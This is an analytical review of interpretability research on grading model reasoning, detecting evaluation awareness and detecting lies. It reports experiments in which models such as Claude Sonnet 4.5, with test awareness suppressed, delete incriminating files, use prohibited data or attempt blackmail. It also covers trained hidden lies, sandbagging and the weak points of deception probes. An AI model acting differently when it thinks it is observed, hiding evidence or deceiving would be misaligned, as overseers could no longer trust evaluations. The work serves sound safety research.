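Wang and colleagues also trained linear probes on three models to predict the correct option before the model wrote anything. On the science questions, the probe for Qwen beat always guessing the most common option by 69 percentage points. Its lead was only 18 points in logic and 11 in mathematics, and the probes for the other two models hardly beat that baseline in either subject. This would make sense if a model can recall a fact in one pass but has to write out steps to solve a mathematical problem. But a difference between kinds of task doesn't show how well the model reasoned on any particular question.

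### A direction for reasoning

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to capture the difference between reasoning and recall in a single direction of activation space. They averaged the activations at the end of questions that need reasoning, such as a short sum, and subtracted the average for questions that need recall, such as what the capital of the USA is. They used four families of ordinary models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

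The direction separated the two groups across school subjects and in both English and Chinese. The position of a model's activations along the direction also correlated strongly with GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each question in one benchmark requires, with rank correlations of 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B. However, GPT-4o rated the questions, not the answers, and the activations come from before the model had written any answer. The correlation therefore shows that the model represents what kind of question it faces, but not whether it then reasons.

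The steering results are better evidence that the direction affects the answers. Adding it raised accuracy on reasoning questions by up to 15.5 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B, but by about one point at most for Mistral. The researchers also selected 184 questions on which the model was wrong and its position along the direction contradicted GPT-4o's rating. Steering towards the side that matched the rating corrected 21% of them, but any disturbance that changed the answers would have corrected some, because they all started out wrong.

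Hong and colleagues' most relevant experiment for evaluation used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and GSM-Symbolic, which varies the numbers and other details in 100 of them to produce 5,000 new problems. Subtracting the reasoning direction lowered accuracy more on the new problems than on the originals, and a slight subtraction raised accuracy a little on the originals. They suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly answered it from memory. If so, the direction could help detect leaked benchmarks. But the new problems might just be harder, in which case almost any disturbance to the models would lower accuracy more on them. Subtracting a random direction of the same length would test this.

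*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) examined what such a direction might be detecting. Nabi recorded the activations of a small Qwen model on 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions. A single direction separated the two groups with an AUC of 1.00, but a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.99, so nearly all of the separation could come from vocabulary. In the first version of the dataset, prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.994, which fell to 0.66 after the lengths were matched.

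Nabi then compared the model with a version trained with reinforcement learning. A direction newly fitted to that version worked just as well, but its cosine similarity to the old one averaged only 0.45 across the layers. Nabi didn't report how well the old direction separates the groups in the new model. It may still work fairly well, since two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.03, but an evaluator would have to check.

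### Can a probe recognise a correct answer?

These signals concern the question or the general style of processing. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for a signal closer to a grade. A long chain of thought often reaches several intermediate answers, and they trained a probe to predict whether each one is correct.

The researchers studied six reasoning models, five of which were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They split each chain of thought at expressions like "wait" and "double-check", so that every passage contained one intermediate answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with the true one. The probe received the last layer's activation at the last token of the passage. It could have one hidden layer, but a linear probe often did as well.

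Most of the probes had an AUC above 0.7 on the kind of problem they were trained on, and one exceeded 0.9 on AIME. They did better on mathematics than on logic. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama imitator, a probe trained on GSM8K problems scored 0.80 on harder competition problems but 0.56 on logic puzzles. Even a probe trained on logic puzzles scored only 0.67 on them. The GSM8K probe's confidence was also unreliable on AIME, where it differed from the actual share of correct answers by about 25 percentage points on average. Stopping a model once the probe was confident enough saved up to 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy.

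Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether their answers are right. The Llama model's probe had an AUC of 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.84 on the competition problems, but a probe could get similar scores by detecting which questions are easy. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with 90% of the intermediate answers correct, and half are hard, with 30% correct. A probe that detected only whether a question is easy would have an AUC of 0.81.

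Another of their results suggests that question difficulty doesn't fully explain the probe's accuracy. Accuracy peaked at 79% at the intermediate answer and was 14% lower a tenth of the way into the passage. The question's difficulty hardly changes over the passage, so the later activations seem to contain information about the answer. A cleaner test would have the probe rank right and wrong answers to the same question.

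Even if a probe passed this test, that wouldn't show that the model uses the information. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide some causal evidence in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*. They used DeepSeek-R1's training recipe to teach a model CountDown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Disabling as few as three attention heads stopped the model from verifying its results, and the researchers found similar components in a general DeepSeek-R1 model. But in CountDown the model only has to compare its result with a target in the prompt, which is much simpler than judging whether a mathematical argument is sound.

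### Turning each step into a graph

A correctness probe does not explain what went wrong, so Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, sought a method that might. They used an attribution graph for each written step and looked for properties that distinguish the graphs of wrong steps from those of correct ones. They chose Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, because a reasoning model's searching and backtracking could obscure the individual steps.

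The researchers replaced the model's MLPs with networks of sparsely active features, as in the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew each graph at the end of the step and kept the parts responsible for about 80% of the total influence on the output. They then summarized the graph in numbers, such as how many features it contains, how strongly they are active, which layers they come from, how densely they are connected and how uncertain the model is about its next token. They trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong.

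The steps came from Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K. On the first two, the researchers kept a label only if a computer program and a larger Llama model agreed on it. On GSM8K, the larger model alone decided. The classifier had to beat ten other methods, five based on output probabilities and five on activations:

| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | AUC of the graph classifier | AUC of the best other method | Correct steps flagged when it catches 95% of errors |
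|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 0.2% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% |

The graph classifier scored highest on every task, with a wide margin on arithmetic. But the activation probes it beat were weak. On two of the three tasks, they worked best on the embedding layer, which represents the words before the model has processed them. None of the ten methods had a language model read the step, although the GSM8K labels were made that way.

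The results in the last column are also worse than they look, because errors are rare. About 120 of every 10,000 arithmetic steps are wrong. To catch 114 of them, the classifier would also flag roughly 3,700 correct steps, so about 3% of the steps it flagged would be wrong. On GSM8K, 8% of flagged steps would be wrong, compared with 6.6% of all steps. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

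The classifier's performance also depended heavily on the task. On GSM8K, its AUC was 0.57 when it was trained only on arithmetic and 0.44, worse than guessing, when it was trained only on Boolean expressions. Training on all three tasks together nearly matched the scores from training on each task alone for arithmetic and GSM8K, but on Boolean expressions the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.65. So a classifier can learn several kinds of error at once, but there is little sign of a general pattern that marks bad reasoning.

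Some of the results may again reflect difficulty. Zhao and colleagues also drew the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being graded. On GSM8K, this graph predicted errors as well as the one drawn after the step, with an AUC of 0.70 for both, so the classifier could be recognising places where the model is likely to make mistakes. On arithmetic, the AUC rose from 0.86 before the step to 0.92 after it, so the finished step added information. The method also still outperformed the other methods on arithmetic when the researchers compared only expressions with the same number of operations, which makes difficulty a less likely explanation for that task.

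The usefulness of a much simpler signal also depends on the domain. *EvalQReason* (Freja, Catak and colleagues, 2026) averaged a model's next-token probabilities over each reasoning step and measured how far the average shifted from one step to the next. On mathematics, a classifier using these shifts predicted with an AUC of up to 0.97 whether the final answer was correct. On medical exam questions, the shifts contained almost no useful signal.

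### Cheaper checks

A short program can check each calculation in two of Zhao and colleagues' three tasks, so no one needs a graph of the model's internals to grade them. The researchers know this and chose the tasks for their reliable labels. They call their method too computationally intensive for practical use as a verifier. A graph is also unnecessary for other reasoning that a computer can check directly. For example, a proof checker can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, whatever happened inside the model that wrote it.

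Developers can also train models to reason in such a form. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) had models write a graph of calculations instead of ordinary text, and a program executed the graph to get the answer. The answer therefore necessarily follows from the written reasoning, and the outputs were up to five or six times shorter than with standard training. For reasoning in ordinary language, *LCoT-GV* (2026) builds a graph from the written steps, using small models to judge the logical relations between sentences. This method requires no access to the weights.

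Altering questions is a good way to check for memorised answers and shortcuts. Shuffling the premises exposed the models that ignored the order of operations. Wang and colleagues tested six models by replacing the correct option with "none of the above", which then became the right answer. Accuracy fell sharply on the science questions, but adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option had little effect. The models seem to have relied on recognising the correct option, though they may just be reluctant to choose "none of the above". Written reasoning reduced the drop for some models on mathematics but didn't eliminate it.

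An altered question tests how a model handles a family of problems. It can't establish how the model reached a particular answer, which an internal signal might. Formal checks also don't exist for most medical or legal reasoning, where an internal grade would be particularly useful. There are no results in those fields for Zhang and colleagues' probes or Zhao and colleagues' graphs, and Freja and colleagues' medical results are discouraging.

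### Finding the fault

Internal signals may also help explain why a step is wrong, which a check that only marks errors can't do. Zhao and colleagues' model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly got 14 for the inner sum, but then multiplied by 7 before adding 7 and got 105. The graph contained a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected a second error, which involved a minus sign, by amplifying a feature that had been too weak.

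These two cases are a promising start for debugging, but they don't validate the classifier's grades. The researchers changed a single feature with a recognisable meaning, whereas the classifier relies on overall properties of the graph. The multiplication feature was also in the last layer, just before the model chooses its next word. Suppressing it may have worked mainly by stopping the model from writing "Multiply", and forbidding that word at the start of the step might have corrected the answer just as well.

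## Can internals show that a model behaves well because it is being tested?

A model that reasons well may still behave badly, so safety teams also test behaviour. They put the model in an invented situation where it could do harm, such as one where it has access to an email account containing material for blackmail, and count how often it does. The count is useful only if the model would act similarly in a real situation. If it recognises the test and behaves better as a result, the test underestimates the risk, however many scenarios the team runs.

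Evaluation awareness is a model's representation, stated or not, that it is being tested. By autumn 2025 it was complicating evaluations. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". Anthropic chose not to publish full results for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder. The model had often stated that these were tests, according to its system card, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison.

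### Why silence settles little

One remedy is to discard every run in which the model says it suspects a test, but this works only if the model always mentions its suspicion. In one run of the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to translate its activations into text, one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". As models gain control over their written reasoning, a model's not mentioning a test also becomes weaker evidence that it suspects nothing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the most capable it has tested at controlling that text.

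In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared six open models' internal awareness of being tested with the awareness they expressed in their answers. They built a direction in each model's activations from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, this direction separated ordinary user requests from an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. A second language model scored how clearly each answer expressed awareness. The two measures hardly agreed on individual prompts, with rank correlations below 0.19 at every layer.

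This doesn't establish that the models were aware of being tested but didn't say so. At least 93.9% of each model's answers got the lowest possible score for stated awareness, which leaves little variation to predict. In four of the six models, a random direction did at least as well as the probe. The probe may also have been detecting the subject or style of the prompts.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment

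Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the most detailed attempt to find out whether unstated awareness of being tested improves a model's behaviour. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of an unfinished version of Sonnet 4.5. They then looked for features that were more active in the final model than in an early version, instead of choosing a direction in advance.

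One set of prompts was made up of "honeypots", artificial scenarios that tempt a model to do something harmful, often for its own benefit. On these prompts, activity rose most in a feature the researchers labelled "fake or suspicious content". Activity also rose on some of the safety tests in features for fictional content, machine-generated text, and AI safety discussions. On the honeypots, the researchers measured activity only while the model read the prompt, so it couldn't simply reflect the model's later remarks about a test.

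They also compared next-token scores with those of the older Claude Sonnet 4, using a formula that exaggerates the difference between the two models:

s(amplified) = s(4.5) + α · (s(4.5) − s(4))

Setting α = 0 gives ordinary Sonnet 4.5. With α = 1, the model said more often, and in many cases sooner, that the honeypots were tests, including in one scenario where ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had treated the situation as real. The suspicion may therefore have been affecting the ordinary model's probabilities without appearing in its text. But the UK AI Security Institute found that Sonnet 4.5 wasn't especially good at recognising tests when asked to. Anthropic thinks that the ability may have existed early on and that training made the model more inclined to use it.

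To test whether this affected behaviour, the researchers collected 14 directions. Ten were autoencoder features, including the four already mentioned and others with labels like "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They suppressed one direction at a time by steering against it at every token, and chose the steering strength by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that left the text coherent.

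| Test | Unaltered model states that it is a test | Unaltered model takes misaligned action | Misaligned action with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

All 14 directions reduced stated awareness on the honeypots, but most produced misaligned actions in 5% of cases or fewer, and some in none. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random autoencoder features at the same strength as the chosen ones. This reduced stated awareness less and produced no misaligned actions, so the chosen features' effects probably don't come from general disruption. The control is weaker for the four directions from prompt pairs, because the researchers didn't scale those to the same length.

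The most striking example came from one of those four. In this honeypot, the model has been sharing a company's proprietary techniques, and a compliance scan is about to expose it. A maintenance window would let it delete the evidence without leaving a log. Unaltered Sonnet 4.5 refused and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction that contrasts testing with ordinary conversation, the model completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

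The researchers also suppressed the directions during longer audits, in which another model plays the user and controls the environment. When they suppressed "fake or suspicious content", Sonnet 4.5 trained a model on user data marked "DO NOT USE" in one audit, and in another it put a mine's output ahead of the villagers its runoff was poisoning. Most of the increase in misbehaviour came from the model going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing its own goals. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, and suspects that recognising a test makes the model pay more attention to its ethical principles.

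An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the same interventions. It sometimes took misaligned actions on the honeypots more often than Sonnet 4, while the final version never exceeded Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on awareness, but that awareness also accounts for some of the improvement. The honeypots closely resembled scenarios Anthropic had used in training, so the model could have learned to associate signs of artificiality with the behaviour that earned reward.

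### Removing the words for a test

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a different intervention on the same model. While Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the blackmail scenario, the Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fictional" in its activations. Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for 28 words and word fragments, including "mock", "simulation" and "testing", and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

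Stated awareness fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs (7%). The method partly explains the fall in stated awareness, because the removed lens direction for "testing" makes the model more likely to write "testing". The rise in blackmail is more informative, since none of the removed words relates to blackmail. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused, arguing that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation.

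### Signs of awareness in later models

The result was different for Claude Opus 4.5. In Anthropic's experiments, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested again made it mention tests less often, but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had not trained Opus 4.5 on honeypot-like prompts. Tim Hua, an outside researcher who works on the same problem, discusses these experiments in *Tim Hua's Shortform* and tentatively suggests that the model relied less on the thought of a test as a reminder to behave well.

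For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure awareness of being tested without changing the model. They took 50 random tokens from the responses in each transcript and used an NLA to describe the activations. A transcript counted as aware if a grader found awareness in at least one description. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 safety and capability tests. On seven of those ten, no response contained a statement of awareness. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive coding and 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai, according to Anthropic.

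A single flagged description is enough to count a transcript as aware, so the measure is sensitive to grader errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. That error rate would not explain the observed rates of 16% and 26%, but some of the flagged transcripts may not reflect suspicion. Some descriptions on SWE-bench Verified named the benchmark, and a model can recognise a well-known set of problems without suspecting a safety test.

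Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure responds to changes that should affect the belief. Steering the model towards awareness raised the measured rate on all six tests they tried, and steering away lowered it. This is fairly weak support, because they added the steering direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA could have been describing that direction. Making the prompts more realistic is a better check. On all 11 tests where the researchers did this, the measured rate stayed the same or fell, although some differences were within the noise. They recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

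Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview extends this to automated audits, reading the activation just before each reply. It reports awareness of being tested in 7.6% of the model's turns, usually without the model saying so, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In one audit, Mythos Preview refused to help buy enriched uranium and reasoned about nuclear proliferation, while the NLA described a "safety evaluation context". In transcripts of Anthropic's internal coding work, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed awareness. But most of that work didn't involve high-stakes situations like those in the audits, and Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of awareness could be more common in such situations. A separate probe for awareness agreed only weakly with the NLA.

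In an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic also suppressed directions for test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. The model became more willing to cooperate with misuse, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Control directions came from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station, and had smaller or non-significant effects. Even with awareness suppressed, the model behaved better on average than unaltered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

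In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 stated awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The reported effect on its behaviour had so far been modest. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Mowshowitz, also reports more signs of evaluation awareness. This alone doesn't show that the model's internals changed, because the increase could come from more frequent statements in its text.

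### Does the direction stand for being tested?

These experiments show how a model would behave outside a test only if three assumptions hold. The suppressed direction must represent the model's belief that it is being tested. Suppressing it must change that belief and nothing else that affects the behaviour. And without the belief, the model must act in the test as it would in a real situation.

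Most of the 14 directions for Sonnet 4.5 appear from their labels to encode fiction, fantasy or artificiality. Only two came from prompts that mention testing an AI. A model can represent a text as fiction without representing the conversation as a test, for example when it helps a novelist write a crime scene.

The "fake or suspicious content" feature is especially problematic, even though suppressing it had some of the broadest effects in the audits. It promotes the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and a model needs something like it in real use to spot a forged invoice or a phishing email. If suppressing it makes the model worse at recognising deception, the model may follow harmful instructions that it would otherwise have refused both in tests and outside them.

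Prompt pairs that mention evaluation can have a similar flaw. Heidari and colleagues contrast a real user with an AI evaluator, so their direction might encode talking to an AI rather than being tested. Researchers often validate a direction by checking whether it separates tests from ordinary use in new data. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) does this, but plots only how far the AUC is from 0.5. A direction that ranks tests below ordinary use can therefore score as well as one that ranks them above, although ranking them below should count against the direction's label. If small models rely on format, as the paper's title suggests, a direction from a small model may also mostly detect the layout of an exam question.

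A comment on Hua's post proposes taking real requests and turning each into an artificial one that is otherwise nearly identical. Hua doubts that current open models could tell the real requests from the artificial ones.

Anthropic's best reply is that the features also predict behaviour when nobody steers the model. It had an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 respond ten times to each of 100 honeypots. Feature activity on the prompt alone weakly predicted whether the model called the scenario a test. Among responses that didn't call it a test, feature activity also weakly predicted whether the model misbehaved. Anthropic stresses that the features explain only a small part of the variation. They could still matter more than this suggests, because a feature that is highly active on every honeypot can't explain differences between them.

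### Does suppressing it change only that belief?

Hua would be more confident that steering suppresses the model's awareness of being tested if it reduced stated awareness to zero. A commenter objects that steering might reduce these statements by making the model less willing to say controversial things, or less aware of what influences its decisions. The model could then still believe it is being tested, and that belief could still affect its behaviour. Hua replies that stated and unstated awareness probably fall together, especially when the steering direction comes from contrasting prompts rather than from examples of the model stating its awareness. This reply doesn't fully cover Anthropic's autoencoder features, because Anthropic found some of them by looking at which features were active during such statements.

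The direction could also affect the model's willingness to refuse, regardless of what it believes about the situation. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) tested this on 176 tasks that ask an agent to do harm. Steering against a direction derived from 16 pairs of evaluation and deployment prompts cut refusals from 31.0% to 23.1%, but stated awareness only from 14.0% to 11.0%. Changing selected neurons reduced stated awareness far more at a similar refusal rate. This suggests that steering lowers refusals at least partly through something other than awareness.

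Anthropic can't rule out this possibility for Sonnet 4.5 but thinks it's unlikely, because its prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour and the texts that activate its features don't seem to be about ethics. Still, a direction can affect refusal even if the prompts used to find it don't mention refusing.

Another possibility is that the steering degraded the model's reasoning or made it take every available action without much thought. When Sonnet 4.5 deleted the incriminating files, it didn't discuss the decision, which Anthropic notes is unusual when the unaltered model misbehaves in such scenarios. The audit with the prohibited data is better evidence of a real choice, because the model wrote that using the data violated the policy and gave the competitive pressure as its reason for using it anyway.

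### Would the model act that way in earnest?

Even if steering affects only the model's belief that it is being tested, it may change that belief by the wrong amount. The researchers increased the steering strength until they saw clear effects, which could make the model less suspicious than it ever is in real use. Steering could also leave some of the awareness in place, and the true rate of misbehaviour would then be higher than the measured one. Adjusting the strength until internal readings match those from real conversations would be more principled, provided the readings are valid.

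Hua and his colleagues tested steering on models they had trained to act differently in tests and in deployment, so they knew what behaviour it should reveal. Steering brought out the deployment behaviour on test prompts. It can therefore reveal hidden behaviour when a model has learned to change its behaviour when it recognises a test. Nobody has deliberately trained Sonnet 4.5 to do this, so the results of steering it can't be checked against a known answer.

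The result is also ambiguous when suppressing a model's awareness of being tested doesn't change its behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing awareness in the open model Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B barely affected its self-preservation score, while steering it towards awareness lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. Awareness could evidently change this model's behaviour, but perhaps there was little to suppress, since words expressing awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the unsteered answers. The same may be true of Sonnet 4.5 on the financial crimes test, where it rarely mentioned a test.

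In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Mowshowitz points out that Sonnet 4.5 also improved on tests it couldn't distinguish from real requests, which is evidence that doesn't depend on steering. A comment on the LessWrong version objects that a scheming model would misbehave only very rarely, so good behaviour on such tests is weak evidence against scheming. The steering studies have the same limitation, because an experiment with 180 runs would almost certainly miss something that a model does once in 10,000 runs.

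### What a release decision could use

Misbehaviour in real use could be more common than the 8% or 9% found in the honeypots, because steering may leave the model with some awareness that it is being tested and the honeypots cover few situations. It could also be less common, because the steering itself may have caused some of the misaligned actions.

Comparisons between models are more useful. On the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in at most a few percent of cases when steering suppressed its awareness of being tested, while unaltered Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40%. The real gap could be even larger if Sonnet 4 also recognised some of the tests and behaved better because of it. Assuming the steering removed most of Sonnet 4.5's awareness, the comparison is good evidence that its improvement on that test isn't mainly due to awareness.

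If a model misbehaves more when its awareness of being tested is suppressed, with no similar increase in the controls, its original score may be too favourable. That result justifies further tests before release, and perhaps tighter limits on what the model can do unsupervised. Finding no increase is a much weaker reason to relax such limits, especially when nobody knows whether the model was aware of the test to begin with.

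Internal readings can also help developers find unrealistic tests and check whether rewriting them has helped. This use needs the fewest assumptions, because a test that the model represents as fictional or odd needs rewriting even if the model doesn't represent it as an evaluation. Anthropic says that even a thorough understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests probably isn't enough, and that evaluators also need to observe the model in fully realistic ones.

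## How far can a detector's verdict be trusted on a new model?

If a probe caught nearly every lie in a set of test transcripts, that record is relevant to a new model only if the lies in the test set resemble those the new model might tell. To check that, researchers need transcripts in which they know a model was deceiving someone, and such transcripts are hard to obtain.

### What counts as a known lie?

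Most researchers in this area define a lie as an assertion that the model believes to be false. A wrong answer isn't enough, since the model may be mistaken, so researchers tell a model to lie, give it a role in which lying makes sense, or train it to lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that all of these methods leave doubt about whether the responses labelled as lies are lies.

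The three Google DeepMind researchers are mainly concerned with strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something, as a poker player does when bluffing. Much deceptive behaviour is simpler, like an opossum playing dead by instinct. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to any user named Alice is probably more like the opossum. A detector could catch that model every time and still miss strategic deception.

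It is also unclear whether a model is being dishonest when it role-plays. In one scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model is a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reply with "I snap to attention" and then assured the President that all was well. MASK would label this dishonest, but Gemini may just have been writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini to guess the job of whoever wrote such prompts, it often answered AI safety researcher, a guess it rarely made for prompts from real products.

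A prompt may also change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise, and Smith and colleagues think its belief may have changed. If so, its false claim to be Qwen would be sincere.

Training a model to lie doesn't ensure that its false statements are lies either. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) surveyed seven families of open models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. The paper also checked a dataset that counts a wrong answer to a question about dangerous knowledge as a lie. For 34% of the supposed lies, the model used as a checker disagreed with the answer key, so some of them may have been correct answers.

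To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already have some way to expose the lie. A detector's test set therefore leaves out lies that no method can expose.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. One is to use only cases where the model states its intention to deceive in its chain of thought. They think this works for current models, but it can't show whether a detector would catch deception that the model doesn't put into words. They argue that nobody can yet test whether detectors work on strategic deception, not that detectors will fail on it.

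### A probe for the intention to deceive

The best-known deception probe comes from a 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. In each training pair, the model's reply is the same factual statement, but one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. A linear probe learns to distinguish the two cases using the model's activations. The researchers leave out the last five tokens, so the probe gets the activations for "The blue whale is the…" but not for the words that make the statement true or false. This is meant to make it detect the intention to deceive rather than the falsehood.

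The probe transferred well to more realistic cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading, with AUCs above 0.96. The study also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a cut-off meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The cut-off should be the score that 1% of ordinary responses exceed, but the code calculated it from the scores of individual tokens. With the corrected cut-off, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive responses in the role-playing test. This drop means the corrected cut-off is higher, so the original must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses. The mistake doesn't affect the AUC, which doesn't depend on a chosen cut-off.

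### Other kinds of lie

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B and tested the probe on ten datasets, where its average AUC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game whose prompt explicitly instructs the model to lie, but 0.374, worse than guessing, on a part of MASK where the model is pressured to contradict facts it has learned.

They then trained probes with dozens of other pairs of instructions. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this required the test labels. They recommend that each organisation select a probe for the kind of deception it fears most. This is sensible if the organisation knows what to look for, but it doesn't help much with kinds of deception nobody expected.

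A detector can fail in this way even when the activations contain the information it needs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's role-played lies. It had an AUC of 0.874 on one insider-trading test, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the new tasks scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The first probe had apparently learned features specific to the role-play. To remove these, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe the main directions in the training activations and kept the directions whose descriptions sounded most general. This raised the second insider-trading score to 0.881, but the sandbagging score only to 0.662.

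The most revealing test may be one where a lie and an honest answer use the same words. It comes from Liars' Bench, a large collection of lies by four open models. A model is asked whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. "I do not know the answer" is a lie if the model has shown it can answer the question, and honest if it really doesn't know.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports that the benchmark's standard probe had an AUC of 0.12 on this test for Llama 3.3 70B. A rule that only checked whether the reply denied knowledge scored 0.916, because nearly all the lies were denials. A probe could therefore reach an AUC of 0.9 on this dataset without having learned anything about lying.

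Al Zami and colleagues compared activations on questions the model can answer with activations on questions nobody can, adding the same denial of knowledge after both. The resulting activation direction separated false denials from identically worded honest ones on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. They also evaluated six detectors across the whole benchmark, allowing each to flag 1% of the honest answers in every dataset. No detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

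### Lies that a model has learned to tell

Instructed lies may differ from lies that come from training, which are the greater worry in a new model. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models to hide something, starting from two Qwen reasoning models. One of the 13 was trained to treat the user as a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but if the user asks about their gender, its answer is that it has no information. The assumption appears openly in its chain of thought, and the researchers kept only responses where they could find it there.

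The study tested the Apollo probe and two other detectors. One is a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?". The other looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

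| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, instructed lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A chain-of-thought monitor scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the chain of thought, which gave the monitor an advantage.

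The Apollo probe's AUC of 0.75 means that it still scored a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time. Its balanced accuracy was near chance because the cut-off had been set on ordinary responses and no longer suited the scores. If every score is lower on a new task, for example, the ranking can stay the same while no score reaches the cut-off. A developer could set a better cut-off using labelled lies from the new model, but would have little need for the detector if those labels were available.

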